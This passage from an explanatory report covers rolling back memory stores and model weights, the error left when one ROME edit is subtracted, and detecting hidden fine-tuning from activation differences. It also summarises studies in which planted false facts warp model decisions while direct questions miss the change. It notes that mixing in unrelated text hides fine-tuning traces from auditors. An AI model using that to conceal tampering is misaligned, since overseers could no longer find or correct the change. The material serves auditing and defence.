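MemLineage's checks on sensitive actions protect less well against changes to the agent's attitudes, because the design still lets the agent use untrusted records for ordinary answers. If one of those records contains a rumour about supplier B, the agent could refuse to cancel an order on that basis but still repeat the rumour to a manager who asks which supplier to choose. A company worried about bias would need to apply the checks to recommendations as well as payments.

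### Restoring a whole store or model

The simplest way to undo record edits is to restore a snapshot, a full copy of the store from before the edits. Even if the weights and software haven't changed, the agent's answers may still differ from its earlier ones, because text generation is partly random and some searches favour recent records. If a snapshot taken in May is restored in October, its records will have lower recency scores than they had in May.

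Restoring a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved before the change, undoes fine-tuning, model editing and unlearning, even if nobody understands what those methods changed. A company that rents a model over the internet usually relies on the provider to keep the old version available.

Restoring only the weights or only the memory store may not be enough. If the manufacturer fine-tunes its agent and later returns to the old checkpoint, the store still holds whatever the fine-tuned agent wrote. Similarly, after an edited self-description was changed back to the original, records written under the edited version preserved most of its effect. The operator should therefore save the store and the weights together and note which model wrote each record.

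Restoring either copy does not undo what happened outside the system. Ding and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rollback: restoring stored information, reversing a partly finished task, and undoing an effect such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works they reviewed offer any of these, and they believe the third kind is the rarest. Restoring a memory store can also cause new errors. If the snapshot predates an order to Supplier A, the agent has no record of the order and might buy the same parts again.

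### Reversing one change among many

Restoring the whole memory to an earlier state also discards good changes made since then. Suppose the buyer made a mistaken edit in May and the agent has saved 300 useful records since. A full restore would delete those records, but with a version history the buyer can restore the old text of the one edited record and keep the rest. Any records the agent derived from the mistaken version then have to be withdrawn and rebuilt, as after any other correction.

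For weights, even the first step is difficult. ROME adds a matrix $\Delta_1$ to the original weights $W_0$, so a developer who saved $\Delta_1$ can subtract it again. That works perfectly if nothing else has changed. But a second edit, $\Delta_2$, starts from weights that already include the first, so its key $k_2$ produces the intended value $v_2$ only while both edits are in place. Subtracting the first edit then gives

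$$(W_0 + \Delta_2)\,k_2 = v_2 - \Delta_1 k_2$$

The second edit now misses its target by $\Delta_1 k_2$, the amount by which the first edit had changed the output for the second key. The error is small if the two keys have little in common, but it could be noticeable if the edits concerned two similar suppliers.

Fine-tuning does not produce a separate matrix for each example, because every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. To undo the effect of unwanted examples, the developer would have to return to a checkpoint from before they were used and repeat the later training without them. If a system puts new training into a small set of added weights, a bad update stays within that set, as Ding and colleagues point out. Removing the set restores the original model but also removes everything else that was trained into it.

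### Finding traces of fine-tuning

An auditor may suspect that someone has fine-tuned a model without saying so, and may not have a log of changes to check. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to look for such changes. Slocum and colleagues found that SDF changed a model's activations even on unrelated text, and the method relies on this effect.

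The method runs the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averages the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \big(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

Here $h_j$ denotes the activations at position $j$ in a middle layer. One tool translates the difference $\bar\delta_j$ into the words it most resembles. As in the SDF tests, the researchers also amplify the difference while the model generates text. When they did this with a model trained on false facts about baking and asked it for a joke about a barista, it began writing about cakes.

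They gave these activation results to an AI auditor built on GPT-5 and let it ask both models up to five questions. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An auditor without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. Details were much harder to identify. The auditor with the activation results reached one of the two highest grades for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the auditor without them.

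One of the 33 models is especially relevant to attitudes because its developers had given it a love of cats by training it on lists of numbers. Reading the training data would not have revealed this preference, but the auditor found it from the activation results without asking any questions. This result covers only one model and one preference.

The method needs a version of the model from before the fine-tuning, but it doesn't have to be the latest such version. For five false facts in two models, the auditor did about as well with a version from before the model's chat training.

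A developer can also hide the traces, even by accident. Minder and colleagues think the traces arise because all the training documents share a subject, and adding unrelated text weakened them considerably. When they mixed 40,000 documents about a false fact with 40,000 ordinary texts, the auditor no longer reliably identified even the general subject. The full SDF procedure of Slocum and colleagues uses the same proportions. Broad training in conversation also left few or no traces. An auditor who finds no traces therefore can't conclude that the model is unchanged. The study didn't test small edits such as those made by ROME.

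### Correct answers and wrong decisions

Asking the model about the suspected subject is simpler, but its answers can mislead an auditor. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and compared them with models trained on the true versions. They then tested whether the false facts affected the models' decisions as well as their answers.

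In their game, a board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers, so any change in the choice must come from the model. The table shows results for three of the eight models, as percentages.

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False capital chosen in the game | True capital chosen in the game | True capital chosen after true training |
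|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 21.3 | 34.4 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 | 2.8 | 88.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6 | 13.4 | 61.7 | 88.1 |

The models' answers to direct questions suggested that the false facts had almost completely replaced the true ones, but the models used the false facts in only a minority of their decisions in the game. Part of this difference may come from the format, since the game involves groups of cities and the direct test compares just two.

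In a test with half as many false statements, Qwen2.5-0.5B switched from the true capital to the false one on 63 boards, 26 of which involved facts it still answered correctly when asked directly. Training had almost erased its preference for the true answer without reversing it, so a pass-or-fail question missed the change. A broad knowledge test would have helped little. Another model's score fell by 4.4 points after training on false statements, but by nearly as much after training on true ones, so one could tell from the drop that someone had trained the model, but not what they had taught it.

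Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair one model by training it on the true capitals. It preferred the right answer in at least 96% of direct comparisons, yet chose the true capital in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. A model that had never learned the false facts scored 88.4% after the same training. The repaired model rarely chose the false capital, and its yes-or-no answers had become close to random, which suggests that the main problem was lasting damage to how it used the facts, more than a surviving false belief. Most of the ability remained after correction when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Training on the truth therefore can't replace restoring a checkpoint saved before the model learned the false facts.

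A second experiment used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. A model trained on the posts described arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so an auditor who searched for that number would have missed the other 8.

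Tian and Rizoiu also varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the phrase "arrests for arson" still led to the false claim in 58% of answers, while passages with the number 183 and accurate wording about charges never did. The experiment used one model and one news story, but a similar error could occur with an agent fine-tuned on complaints about a supplier. The agent might correctly report that Supplier B had two late deliveries and still blame B for both, so an auditor would have to ask what caused the delays as well as how many there were.
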